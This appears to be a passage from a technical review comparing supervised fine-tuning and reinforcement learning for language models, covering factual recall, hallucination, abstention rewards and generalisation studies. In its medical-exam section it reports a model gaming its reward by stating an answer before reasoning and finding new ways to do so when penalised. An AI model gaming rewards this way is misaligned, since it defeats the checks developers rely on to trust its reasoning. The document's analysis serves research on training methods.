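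To test this, they took held-out questions that a model had got wrong and sampled 128 answers to each from the model before reinforcement learning. The more often the correct answer appeared, the more likely the trained model was to get the question right. Reinforcement learning corrected about 52% of the wrong answers when the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times. Even when it had never appeared, the trained models answered 6% to 13% of the questions correctly.

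A count of zero doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model, since a correct answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 53% chance of not appearing in 128 samples. But some of these corrections could be luck, because a model that changes many of its wrong answers will get some right by chance. A fair test would compare these rates with SFT's on the same questions, but Yang and colleagues report them only for reinforcement learning.

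They also measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With one or two samples, the trained models often matched what the original models achieved with 16 or 32. By 256 samples, the gap between the trained and original models had narrowed substantially. The original models could usually produce the same correct answers with enough attempts.

We would expect this if training mostly moved probability between existing answers, but it is weaker evidence that the original models knew the facts. If a question asks for a year and a model guesses evenly across the right century, 256 samples have a 92% chance of including the right year. The rise in ordinary accuracy is better evidence of stored knowledge, because training on other questions wouldn't make the first answer correct for a model that was only guessing.

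Sampling many answers and returning the most common one brought only small gains, which makes sense because this helps only if the correct answer is already the most common.

The closed-form optimum for RLHF, in which the policy reweights answers it could already give, describes much the same process, but only for prompts in the training data, so it doesn't explain why accuracy also improves on other questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that training strengthens recall in general. A more modest possibility is that the models learned habits that help with many questions, such as giving answers at the expected level of detail. This would fit the large gains on Natural Questions, which accepts few alternative answers, and the lack of gains on SimpleQA, where the models rarely have the fact.

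#### The hardest training questions helped most

Yang and colleagues also trained models on equal-sized subsets of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Training only on questions that a model had failed in all 128 samples gave 83% of the gain from the full data, although such questions made up about 18% of that data. The researchers had expected little from these questions, since a model should almost never earn a reward on them. Questions that the model had answered correctly in 3 to 64 samples gave 70% of the gain, and easier ones gave 31%.

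Rewards on the hardest questions started near zero and rose steadily, probably because models occasionally answered correctly during training and GRPO reinforced those answers. But some of the questions may have been easier than they looked. If the judge rejected a model's usual wording of a correct answer, the question would count as one the model always failed, and the model could then earn the reward by changing its wording slightly.

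Training on SimpleQA's 2,000 training questions brought no gain, although there were about as many of them as in the hardest subset of the other sets. A hard question is useful for training only if the model can produce the correct answer at least occasionally.

### Does SFT teach models to make things up?

SFT has no such requirement, and the hypothesis that Kirk and colleagues took from Yoav Goldberg is based on this difference. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), Goldberg credits the central argument to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. That argument concerns only questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge.

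Suppose the training data include a question about who founded a small company. If the model has already stored the name, SFT strengthens the link between the question and that fact. If it hasn't, SFT still pushes the model to output the name. The model may just memorise the pair, which does little harm. But if it learns anything general from many such pairs, it learns to give plausible names it has no basis for. Goldberg writes that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". Developers can't easily leave these questions out, because they don't know which facts the model has stored.

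Under reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and Goldberg expects invented ones to score badly over time. He concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning for such questions. He also argues more generally that SFT trains a model only on correct answers, while reinforcement learning can also penalize wrong ones.

In the InstructGPT paper, the SFT models made things up less often than the PPO models did. That comparison counted invented details in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, which don't require the model to recall facts, so it is a reasonable challenge to the slogan but not to the argument itself.

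#### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the SFT part of the hypothesis. They used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, and simple questions about people, places and works. For each question, they collected 170 answers from the model using ten prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

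The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training when the validation score peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on unseen questions had dropped. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

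$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. The harm also spread to kinds of question absent from training. For example, learning unknown facts about the locations of places made the model worse at questions about who founded a company. For question types absent from training, the coefficients on $k$ and $u$ were 3.2 and −3.0, so both the benefit and the harm were less than half as large.

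The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the 50th pass, so SFT had interfered with knowledge the model already had.

Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support, as Goldberg's argument predicts. There may also be a simpler mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which a newly learned answer became more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just memorised many new names might therefore give them as answers to the wrong questions, without having learned to make up answers in general.

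The experiment used one model and no reinforcement learning, so it supports only half of Goldberg's argument. Yang and colleagues' results fit the other half. Reinforcement learning benefited most from questions whose correct answers never appeared in 128 samples, while similar questions did the most harm in SFT. GRPO learns from such a question only if the model produces the correct answer itself, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer whether or not the model produces it.

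But this harm is probably too small to explain reinforcement learning's lead. About 18% of Yang and colleagues' training questions were of this kind. If Gekhman and colleagues' formula applied here, learning all of these answers would lower SFT's score by about 1.5 points, while reinforcement learning led by an average of 13 points on Natural Questions. Most of the difference must come from something else, such as the feedback on wrong answers or the much larger number of answers generated during reinforcement learning.

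### Was the comparison with SFT fair?

Reinforcement learning sampled five answers to each question on each of eight passes, so the judge scored 40 answers per question. SFT used a single reference answer per question, repeated on each pass. A comparison with equal numbers of rollouts would be fairer. Rejection fine-tuning comes closer to that, because it also samples repeatedly from the current model, and it scored 9 points below reinforcement learning on Natural Questions. But it didn't train on the wrong answers, and it kept at most one correct answer per question in each round.

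Yang and colleagues describe how they set up DPO and rejection fine-tuning, but not how they chose the learning rate for SFT or when they stopped SFT training. They report that SFT quickly overfitted the training questions. The missing details matter because Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping early prevented most of the damage from unknown facts.

The starting point also complicates the comparison. All three models had already been through SFT and preference training, so the experiment measures what a second round of fine-tuning adds to a finished assistant. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Llama 3's developers made sure its instruction-tuning examples matched what the model knew from pretraining. Further SFT on arbitrary facts could undo some of that work, and Llama was the only one of the three models that SFT made less accurate on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Reinforcement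 learning may also have recovered answers that the earlier training had made less likely. The results might differ if both methods started from models that had only been pretrained.

### Medical exams, and SFT without reasoning

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, started from a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-3B, and tested SFT on shifted questions. They trained the model with PPO on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which come from medical licensing exams. The model earned 1 for the right option, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for output in the wrong format. The shifted questions were 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions.

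The models trained with SFT and with reinforcement learning scored about the same on held-out MedQA questions, but the reinforcement learning model scored about 8 points higher on the shifted questions. Its generalisation gap was therefore also smaller. The 8-point difference is more than three standard errors for a question set of this size.

The SFT model had learned to output a single letter, while the other model wrote out its reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues credit the reasoning for the better generalisation. To find out whether reinforcement learning contributed anything beyond that, they would have needed an SFT model trained on worked solutions. The number of options may also have mattered, since MMLU-Pro questions can have ten and the SFT model had probably had little practice with the later letters.

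The reasoning was not always genuine, either. Partway through training, the model began to start its reasoning by stating an answer, such as "The correct answer is C", and then justifying it. When the researchers penalised this, the model learned other ways to state the answer early.

### A learned reward without human raters

*Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Alignment* (Lins and Xu, 2025) used a method closer to RLHF, called RLA. It started from Llama 3 8B and MS MARCO, a set of search questions with web passages and reference answers. The model gave three answers to each question, and an embedding model measured how similar each was to the reference. In each pair of answers, the one more similar to the reference counted as preferred. The remaining steps followed RLHF, using PPO.

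| Test | Measure | Llama 3 | SFT | RLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, with search results | Word overlap | 24.7 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| TriviaQA, with search results | Exact match | 66.9 | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| TriviaQA, without search results | Exact match | 57.1 | 1.2 | 59.6 |
| TruthfulQA, without search results | Accuracy, one correct option | 37.3 | 31.1 | 37.3 |

SFT was slightly better than RLA on the training source and much worse everywhere else. At face value, this is a large robustness advantage for reinforcement learning, and the paper's abstract says RLA beats SFT by up to 50 times on unfamiliar data.

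That figure depends on SFT's score of 1.2% on TriviaQA without search results, which is too low to be a plausible measure of what the model knew. Lins and Xu blame overfitting. A more specific cause may be that MS MARCO labels many questions as having no answer in the supplied passages. If the training data included such questions, an SFT model could have learned to reply that there is no answer, and would then do so when it received no passages. That would be a real failure to generalise, but developers could fix it by changing the training data. Lins and Xu also report the best of five trials for each score, which can favour whichever method varies more.

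On questions answered from memory, RLA gained only 2.5 points over the original model on TriviaQA and nothing on TruthfulQA. It beat SFT there almost entirely because SFT lowered the model's scores. The reward also has a weakness, because it measures similarity to the reference rather than correctness. An embedding model may give "1869" and "1896" almost the same score.

### Answering when it would be better to abstain

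Accuracy alone doesn't measure how a model handles questions it can't answer. Under the usual correctness reward, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Goldberg expects invented answers to score badly, but that holds only if they score worse than "I don't know."

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) sets out the usual remedy. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, the expected reward for giving it is $q - \lambda(1-q)$, so answering pays only when

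$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the model should always guess. With $\lambda = 1$, it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with $\lambda = 3$, only if its chance of being right is above 75%. A real model may not follow these thresholds, because training is imperfect and its confidence may not match its accuracy.

*KARL* (2026) tested the simple reward and found that accuracy rose, including on out-of-distribution questions, but the models no longer abstained at all and gave many wrong answers. This is probably relevant to Yang and colleagues' models, which were trained with the same kind of reward and a prompt that asked for an answer. Yang and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the models declined to answer before or after training, so some of the gain could come from answering questions that the original models had declined.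 Llama was still wrong on about half of Natural Questions after training.

In *KARL*, a fixed penalty for wrong answers often caused the opposite problem. Models abstained too much, and some came to abstain on every question. On a hard question, a group of sampled answers may contain several wrong ones and one "I don't know". GRPO reinforces the abstention because it scored best in the group. Most of what the models learned about abstaining came from groups like this, so they could learn to abstain even on questions they could have answered.

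*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gave 2 points for a correct final answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. It also gave rewards for correct formatting and for reasoning supported by an external source. The table gives its results on 300 SimpleQA questions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
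| None | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| SFT | 7.7% | 83.3% | 9.0% |
| DPO | 4.0% | 88.0% | 8.0% |
| KnowRL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |

SFT made the model decline less and err more, as Goldberg would expect, but it also produced the most correct answers. KnowRL turned about a quarter of the wrong answers into refusals without adding any correct ones. To maximize the reward for the final answer alone, the model should have answered only when it had at least a two-thirds chance of being right. It still answered 59% of the questions and was right on fewer than 3% of those, far below that threshold.

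The model's tendency to decline questions carried over to unfamiliar ones. On ChineseSimpleQA, a Chinese counterpart to SimpleQA, its share of wrong answers fell from 68% to 58%, although its reasoning was checked against an English source.

With a different reward, a model can become more selective about what it answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty. Before training, the model rarely abstained on PopQA questions, and 22.3% of its answers were correct. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions and 40.2% of its answers were correct, so it answered about 18% of all the questions correctly and 27% incorrectly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can control the trade-off between answering and abstaining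 by adjusting the reward for abstaining, and that moderate values work best in larger models.

SFT can also teach a model to abstain, contrary to Goldberg's claim that only reinforcement learning can. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". After ordinary SFT, stopped at the best validation score, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% correctly and 57% incorrectly when it was trained on the original answers. Longer training reduced accuracy with the original answers, but with the replacements it did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model answered. The method requires sampling 170 answers per question to find out what the model knows.

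## Does the advantage survive when training data are matched?

In most of the comparisons so far, reinforcement learning had something that SFT lacked, such as Kirk and colleagues' extra preference data or the 40 scored answers per question in Yang and colleagues' closed-book experiments. To find out whether reinforcement learning itself makes models more robust, researchers have to give SFT equally good data. Several groups have tried this since Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) published *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, whose title became a slogan for the received view.

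Chu and colleagues used a correctness reward and puzzles that don't require recalling facts, so their results are not direct evidence about RLHF.

### A card game and street directions with new rules

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but the test prompt sets their values at 11, 12 and 13. Given an ace, a three, a six and a king, the model could answer (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) under the training rule and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 under the new one.

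In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets. It learns to turn using compass commands such as "northeast", but the test requires commands such as "slightly left". Both tasks have a text version and an image version.

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts text and images. They gave it some SFT before PPO because reinforcement learning needed a stable output format to work. During PPO, a program checked each attempt and added its feedback to the prompt, and the model could then try again. The table gives scores under the new rules, as the percentage of hands solved in GeneralPoints and of correct steps in V-IRL.

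| Task | Starting score | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score and SFT lowered every one. Most of the difference comes from SFT's losses. In the text version of V-IRL, for example, the two methods end up 90.5 points apart, and SFT's fall accounts for 79.5 of them. The gain from reinforcement learning on the card game may be due to chance. The text scores are consistent with a test of 234 hands, the number used in a later study with the same set-up. If so, the gain from 11.5% to 15.0% is eight extra hands, or about one standard error, whereas the loss from SFT is more than three standard errors.

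Chu and colleagues also changed what the images showed. They trained models on black suits and tested them on red ones, and trained models on routes in one city and tested them in others. What the models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to these changes too, while models trained with SFT again did poorly.

But these gains did not usually shrink the generalisation gap. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) lists the gains on familiar rules beside the same OOD gains. On the text version of GeneralPoints, reinforcement learning added 15.3 points under the familiar rule and 3.5 under the new one, so its gap widened by almost 12 points. It also widened on two of the other three tests and shrank only on V-IRL with images. SFT's gap grew as well, since it did well on the rules it had trained on but its scores fell sharply on the new ones.

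### An earlier SFT checkpoint can do as well

Jin and colleagues asked when during SFT this damage happens. They repeated the experiments with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B, and added a task in which models learned to find the rank of a matrix and then had to compute a determinant. They tested many checkpoints from SFT and, for Llama on GeneralPoints, also started a separate reinforcement-learning run from each one.

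They reproduced the earlier result when they compared the last SFT checkpoint with the model after reinforcement learning. But on all three tasks, an earlier SFT checkpoint did better under the new rules than the final reinforcement-learning model. On the card game, Llama's accuracy under the new rules peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then fell. A developer who tracked only the familiar rule would have had no reason to stop training there, because accuracy on that rule kept rising and loss on unseen hands played under it kept falling.

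Jin and colleagues conclude that models lose OOD performance during SFT and that reinforcement learning restores it, but the recovery depended on the SFT checkpoint where reinforcement learning began. In a set of runs with Qwen and GRPO, reinforcement learning lowered the OOD score from the three earliest checkpoints, raised it from the next eight and lowered it from the last five. Most of these changes were individually small enough to be noise, but such an orderly pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The highest score after reinforcement learning was 19.7%, the same as the highest from SFT alone.

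Their explanation is that the algorithm needs both successes and failures to learn from. For Llama, recovery worked when the SFT model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of familiar hands. Below that range, the model rarely earned a reward, and above it, the model had few failures left to correct and explored less.

The comparison with the best checkpoint is too generous to SFT, because Jin and colleagues identified that checkpoint by its score on the OOD test itself. With 234 hands, a score of 18% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the highest of a dozen or more scores is probably partly due to luck. The result does show that Chu and colleagues' comparison depends on where SFT stops. To choose a stopping point in practice, a developer would need one set of unfamiliar questions for selecting the checkpoint and another for testing it.

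#### The same pattern on ordinary benchmarks

Jin and colleagues also ran SFT on Open-R1, a collection of worked reasoning examples, and then reinforcement learning on mathematics questions. They tested the resulting models on six unfamiliar benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

| Model and benchmark | Before SFT | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
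| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of six | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TruthfulQA | 59.9 | 49.4 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, average of six | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

For the larger model, reinforcement learning recovered about 85% of the average loss, and for the smaller one about 36%. On average, neither model regained the level it had before SFT. (The 5.7-point gain on MMLU-Pro means little, because the scores fit a test of only 70 questions.)

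Jin and colleagues label the scores in the "Before SFT" column as the OOD peak, but the same scores appear elsewhere in their paper as those of the untrained model. These benchmarks therefore show a loss from SFT and then a partial recovery, not an initial OOD gain from SFT that later erodes. Of the three models, the one without either kind of extra training was best at answering unfamiliar questions truthfully.

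Training on the puzzles also affected general question answering. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, Llama scored 81% at its best SFT checkpoint, 62% at the end of SFT and 69% after reinforcement learning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 80%, 70% and 80% at the same three points. All the scores on these extra tests are whole percentages, which suggests that each test used about 100 questions, so only the larger differences are reliable.

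#### Protecting some directions during SFT

If SFT causes the loss, changing SFT might reduce it. Jin and colleagues decomposed the models' weight matrices as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are directions and the entries of $\Sigma$ measure how strongly the matrix acts along them. During training, the directions rotated while the strengths hardly changed. For Llama, restoring some of the old directions recovered part of the lost OOD accuracy.

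They then tried removing the part of each SFT update $G$ that would rotate the $k$ strongest directions:

$$\tilde{G} = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,G\,(I - V_kV_k^\top).$$

On the card game, this version of SFT scored higher than ordinary SFT under the new rule at nine of twelve checkpoints. At checkpoint 800, for example, it scored 11.5%, compared with 6.0% for ordinary SFT, and it was slightly better on familiar hands too. The method still lost accuracy later in training. Jin and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that some of the forgetting can be avoided without a reward.

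### Varying the instructions

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* offers an explanation for why a model that can follow directions through a city gets only 1.3% of steps right when the commands change. In ordinary SFT, the instructions are identical in every training example, so a model can ignore them. In a card game, for example, it learns that a king is worth 10 and never needs to check the prompt.

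The team tested this with GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban prompt required the model to write 1 for up, 2 for down and so on, instead of the usual words. As SFT went on, models increasingly used the words anyway.

To find out whether the models could still solve the puzzles, the team built a version in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words. On Sokoban, success in this version closely followed success on the familiar puzzle. The models could still solve the puzzle, but they were following the old instructions, so the normal test marked their answers wrong.

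The remedy was to vary the instructions during training. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the directions and stated which direction each word meant. The GeneralPoints examples used several values for the face cards and stated them in the prompt. SFT then did much better on unseen instructions, while accuracy on the original ones hardly changed. In the misleading version, success collapsed, as expected if the models were now following the instructions.

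This fixes the failure, but it also makes the test less unfamiliar. A model trained on hundreds of arbitrary command words has been trained to adapt to new ones, even if it never saw the test words. In GeneralPoints, one training rule also gave the jack a value of 7, and one test rule gave all face cards that value. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on a single rule improved performance on new rules. The finding therefore shows that more varied data can make SFT robust to new instructions, but not that SFT does as well as reinforcement learning with the same data.

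#### Harder puzzles need worked solutions

Varied instructions don't help a model solve puzzles harder than those in training. In Sokoban, models trained on small grids with one box and were tested on larger grids and two boxes. In GeneralPoints, the harder tests used numbers from 14 to 19 and hands of five cards. Performance dropped markedly on these harder versions when SFT used only final answers.

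Adding worked reasoning to the training answers greatly improved results. According to the paper's abstract, SFT models trained with both worked reasoning and varied instructions matched or beat the reinforcement-learning baselines on new instructions and harder puzzles. Keeping the model close to its starting point during SFT also helped with new instructions, but less than varying them did, and it could slightly reduce performance on harder puzzles.

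The worked solutions came from Qwen3-8B, which the team had first trained on each puzzle with reinforcement learning. The team then sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones. SFT on these solutions could reproduce what reinforcement learning had found. This supports the view that the content of the training answers matters more than the algorithm that uses them, but it doesn't show that a developer could have obtained equally good answers without reinforcement learning.

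Neither remedy has an obvious equivalent for closed-book questions. When a model gives the wrong date for the opening of the Suez Canal, it usually isn't because it failed to follow the instructions, and worked reasoning can't supply a date it hasn't stored. Varied wording could still help when a model has stored the date but has learned to give it only in response to one kind of question.

### Matching the number of answers

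*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to equalise the data. Hou and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics questions, then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and on twelve tasks from other areas, including science exams, healthcare, planning, flight booking and questions in Chinese and Indonesian.

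Reinforcement learning with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question and a correctness reward, raised the average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. The average on the other tasks is the out-of-distribution score, so SFT had to reach 43.8 to match reinforcement learning.

#### Whose answers SFT learns from

Hou and colleagues first ran SFT on one correct worked solution per question, where they could get one. The general average reached 34.9 when Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, wrote the solutions, and 38.7 when the model that had already been through reinforcement learning wrote them. Both sets of solutions raised mathematics scores about as much as reinforcement learning did, so they differed in how well the training carried over to other tasks.

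A likely reason is that the reinforcement-learning model started from the same pretrained model that was being fine-tuned in SFT. Its solutions were closer to what that model would have produced, so training on them disturbed less of what it had already learned. A little variety still helped, as the best mixture took 70% of its solutions from the reinforcement-learning model and 30% from Qwen3-14B, and scored 40.1.

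#### Four ways to make the amounts equal

SFT used one answer per question, while reinforcement learning used eight. Hou and colleagues therefore built larger SFT datasets, each matched to the reinforcement-learning run in a different way. The table gives the results for solutions from the reinforcement-learning model.

| What they matched | Size of the SFT dataset | Result on the twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|
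| Questions | About 14,500 | 38.7, against 43.8 for reinforcement learning |
| Questions solved at least once during reinforcement learning | About 10,000 | Better than matching all questions |
| Correct rollouts per question | About 39,600 | Slightly below reinforcement learning |
| All rollouts, correct and incorrect | About 138,300 | 43.7, against 43.8 for reinforcement learning |

Removing questions improved the results even though it left less data. GRPO in effect does similar filtering, dropping questions the model always gets wrong or always gets right. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies the same idea in models that take both images and text. According to Hou and colleagues, it attributes part of reinforcement learning's advantage to this implicit selection of medium-difficulty questions and proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap.

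The final dataset also made the computation spent on updating the model roughly equal. To check that the extra answers mattered and not just the extra computation, Hou and colleagues trained on the 39,600 correct solutions for three passes, which takes nearly as much computation as one pass through the full set. The general average was lower than with the full set, as it was when they repeated a half, a quarter or an eighth of the rollouts to make up the difference.

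With all rollouts matched, the evidence supports a tie between SFT and reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues again tried mixtures, and SFT on a dataset with 90% of its answers from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4, 0.6 points ahead of reinforcement learning. They conclude that SFT can generalise better, but the lead has a standard error of about 0.6 and comes from the best of several mixtures. They also trained each model only once, so the standard error leaves out the variation between training runs.

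The two methods also nearly tied with a second pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 42.5 with reinforcement learning and 42.6 with the best SFT mixture. This time the best mixture was half and half, so a developer couldn't just copy the proportions from one model to another.

#### Copying a model that reinforcement learning had trained

The equal scores on the matched datasets are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the answers came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. With the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT scored 36.7, an improvement less than a third as large as that from reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the corresponding scores were closer, at 39.7 and 42.5.

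These results suggest that a model need not undergo reinforcement-learning updates itself to generalise well, because SFT can pass on the benefit through text. They are still a reason for developers to run reinforcement learning, since it produced the best training data.

### Why would more answers help?

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, such as factoring or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often on MMLU-Pro.

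Part of that increase comes from the counting rule. A method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a dataset, so a dataset eight times as large will cover more methods even if the proportions stay the same.

In a more direct test, a model was trained only on solutions that used common methods. On MMLU-Pro, it used rare methods 455 times, and 40 of those uses led to a correct answer. The model trained on the ordinary dataset used rare methods 550 times, and 108 of those led to a correct answer. So the training data did affect which methods the model tried. But the explanation holds only if overall accuracy also fell, and the experiment doesn't report whether it did.

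They also prove a result for a very simple network. Suppose a question has $K$ valid methods, and one of them dominates the SFT data. Reinforcement learning rewards all the valid methods equally, so it spreads probability evenly across them. SFT reproduces their frequencies in the data. The test then presents questions that only one particular method can solve. If $p$ is that method's share of the SFT data, the theorem gives

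$$p \ge \frac{1}{\log K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{SFT error} = O(K^{-3}), \qquad p \le \frac{1}{K} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{SFT accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

Reinforcement learning has an error of order $K^{-3}$ in both cases. With 100 methods, SFT is safe if the method makes up at least 22% of the data and unreliable if it makes up 1% or less. The theorem explains why the balance of methods could matter, but it is less useful for explaining the effect of dataset size, because sampling more answers from the same model doesn't change a method's expected share of the data.

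An explanation based on good methods fits less easily with the incorrect answers in the data. About 71% of the full dataset consisted of solutions with wrong final answers. Reinforcement learning makes such answers less likely, but SFT trained the model to imitate them, and the general average still rose. Hou and colleagues had two language models examine a sample, and they rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with correct ones barely changed the general average, which was 43.4 instead of 43.7.

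This could mean that the model learned useful steps from the solutions, or that it mainly learned to set out its reasoning and finish with an answer that a scoring program could find.

### How much of the gap is answer format?

The scores on MMLU-Pro point towards the second possibility. Most of its questions have ten options, so random guessing should get about 10% right. The SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1%, and two of the mixtures scored 0.7% and 1.2%. Ignorance alone wouldn't put a model that far below chance, so the scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in most of the responses, either because the answer was in an unexpected form or because the model ran out of space before finishing. The training prompts asked for the final answer inside a mathematical typesetting command that draws a box, and a program that looks for a different marker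 would miss it.

This is an inference, since Hou and colleagues don't report how many responses their program failed to read. But the untrained model's score of 9.2% on MMLU-Pro supports it, because Jin and colleagues measured 67.1% for Qwen2.5-7B before SFT. The small question sample and a possible difference in model version can't plausibly explain the whole gap.

The next table shows the general average recalculated without MMLU-Pro and the similar MMLU-Pro+, on which several SFT models also scored 1% to 3%. All the SFT models in the table were trained on one solution per question, because Hou and colleagues had not yet matched the number of rollouts.

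| Model | All twelve tasks | Without the two MMLU-Pro sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the reinforcement-learning model's solutions | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on the 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |

Without these two test sets, reinforcement learning's lead over the 70/30 mixture falls from 3.7 points to 0.2. SFT may therefore have nearly matched reinforcement learning with one answer per question, and much of the benefit of the larger datasets may have been that SFT models learned to answer MMLU-Pro in a form the grading program could read. But leaving out the two sets also removes tests on which reinforcement learning did very well, so the recalculation could hide a real advantage. Regrading the original responses with a more tolerant program would settle whether the advantage is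 real.

Answer format may also have exaggerated the gain from reinforcement learning itself. Four of the twelve tasks accounted for 88% of that gain: the two MMLU-Pro sets, a planning test and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model had scored only 10.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The average gain on the other eight tasks was 1.7 points. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left scores practically unchanged on ARC and on HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare exam questions. Both are closer to factual question answering than the planning and reasoning tests are.

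A person reading a model's answers might not notice a loss of format, but it would still matter to a developer whose software reads them automatically.

### Gains on questions about a model's own behaviour

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can carry over to quite different tasks. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. Even strong models often get these questions wrong. For example, GPT-5.5 predicted that a misleading addition to a school mathematics problem would not change its answer, but the addition changed it from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials.

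Zeng and colleagues found the correct answer to each question by running the model on both prompts and comparing the results. They then rewarded predictions that matched what the model had done, with a smaller bonus for using the requested format. To measure skill, they compared each model with a simple predictor that used only how often each outcome occurred, so always predicting "no change" would earn a model no credit.

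Reinforcement learning raised the overall skill score for three families of open models, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question left out of training. The training data also excluded the four datasets that supplied the test prompts, so the models weren't just repeating familiar examples. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning helps with unfamiliar questions, but the improvement is over the starting model, so it doesn't show an advantage over SFT.

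The studies that compare reinforcement learning with SFT on shifted tasks each controlled only some of these things:

| Study | Held equal | Different, or changed on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Training rules and starting scores; both methods plotted against compute | Answers: reference answers for SFT, the model's own attempts with feedback for reinforcement learning. Checkpoint: late in SFT |
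| Jin and colleagues | Training rules | Checkpoint: many SFT starting points, with the best identified by OOD score. Compute: reinforcement learning came on top of SFT |
| *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* | Puzzles | Prompts: varied instructions for SFT. Answers: worked solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning |
| Hou and colleagues, one answer per question | Source of the questions | Answers and compute: eight rollouts per question for reinforcement learning, one for SFT |
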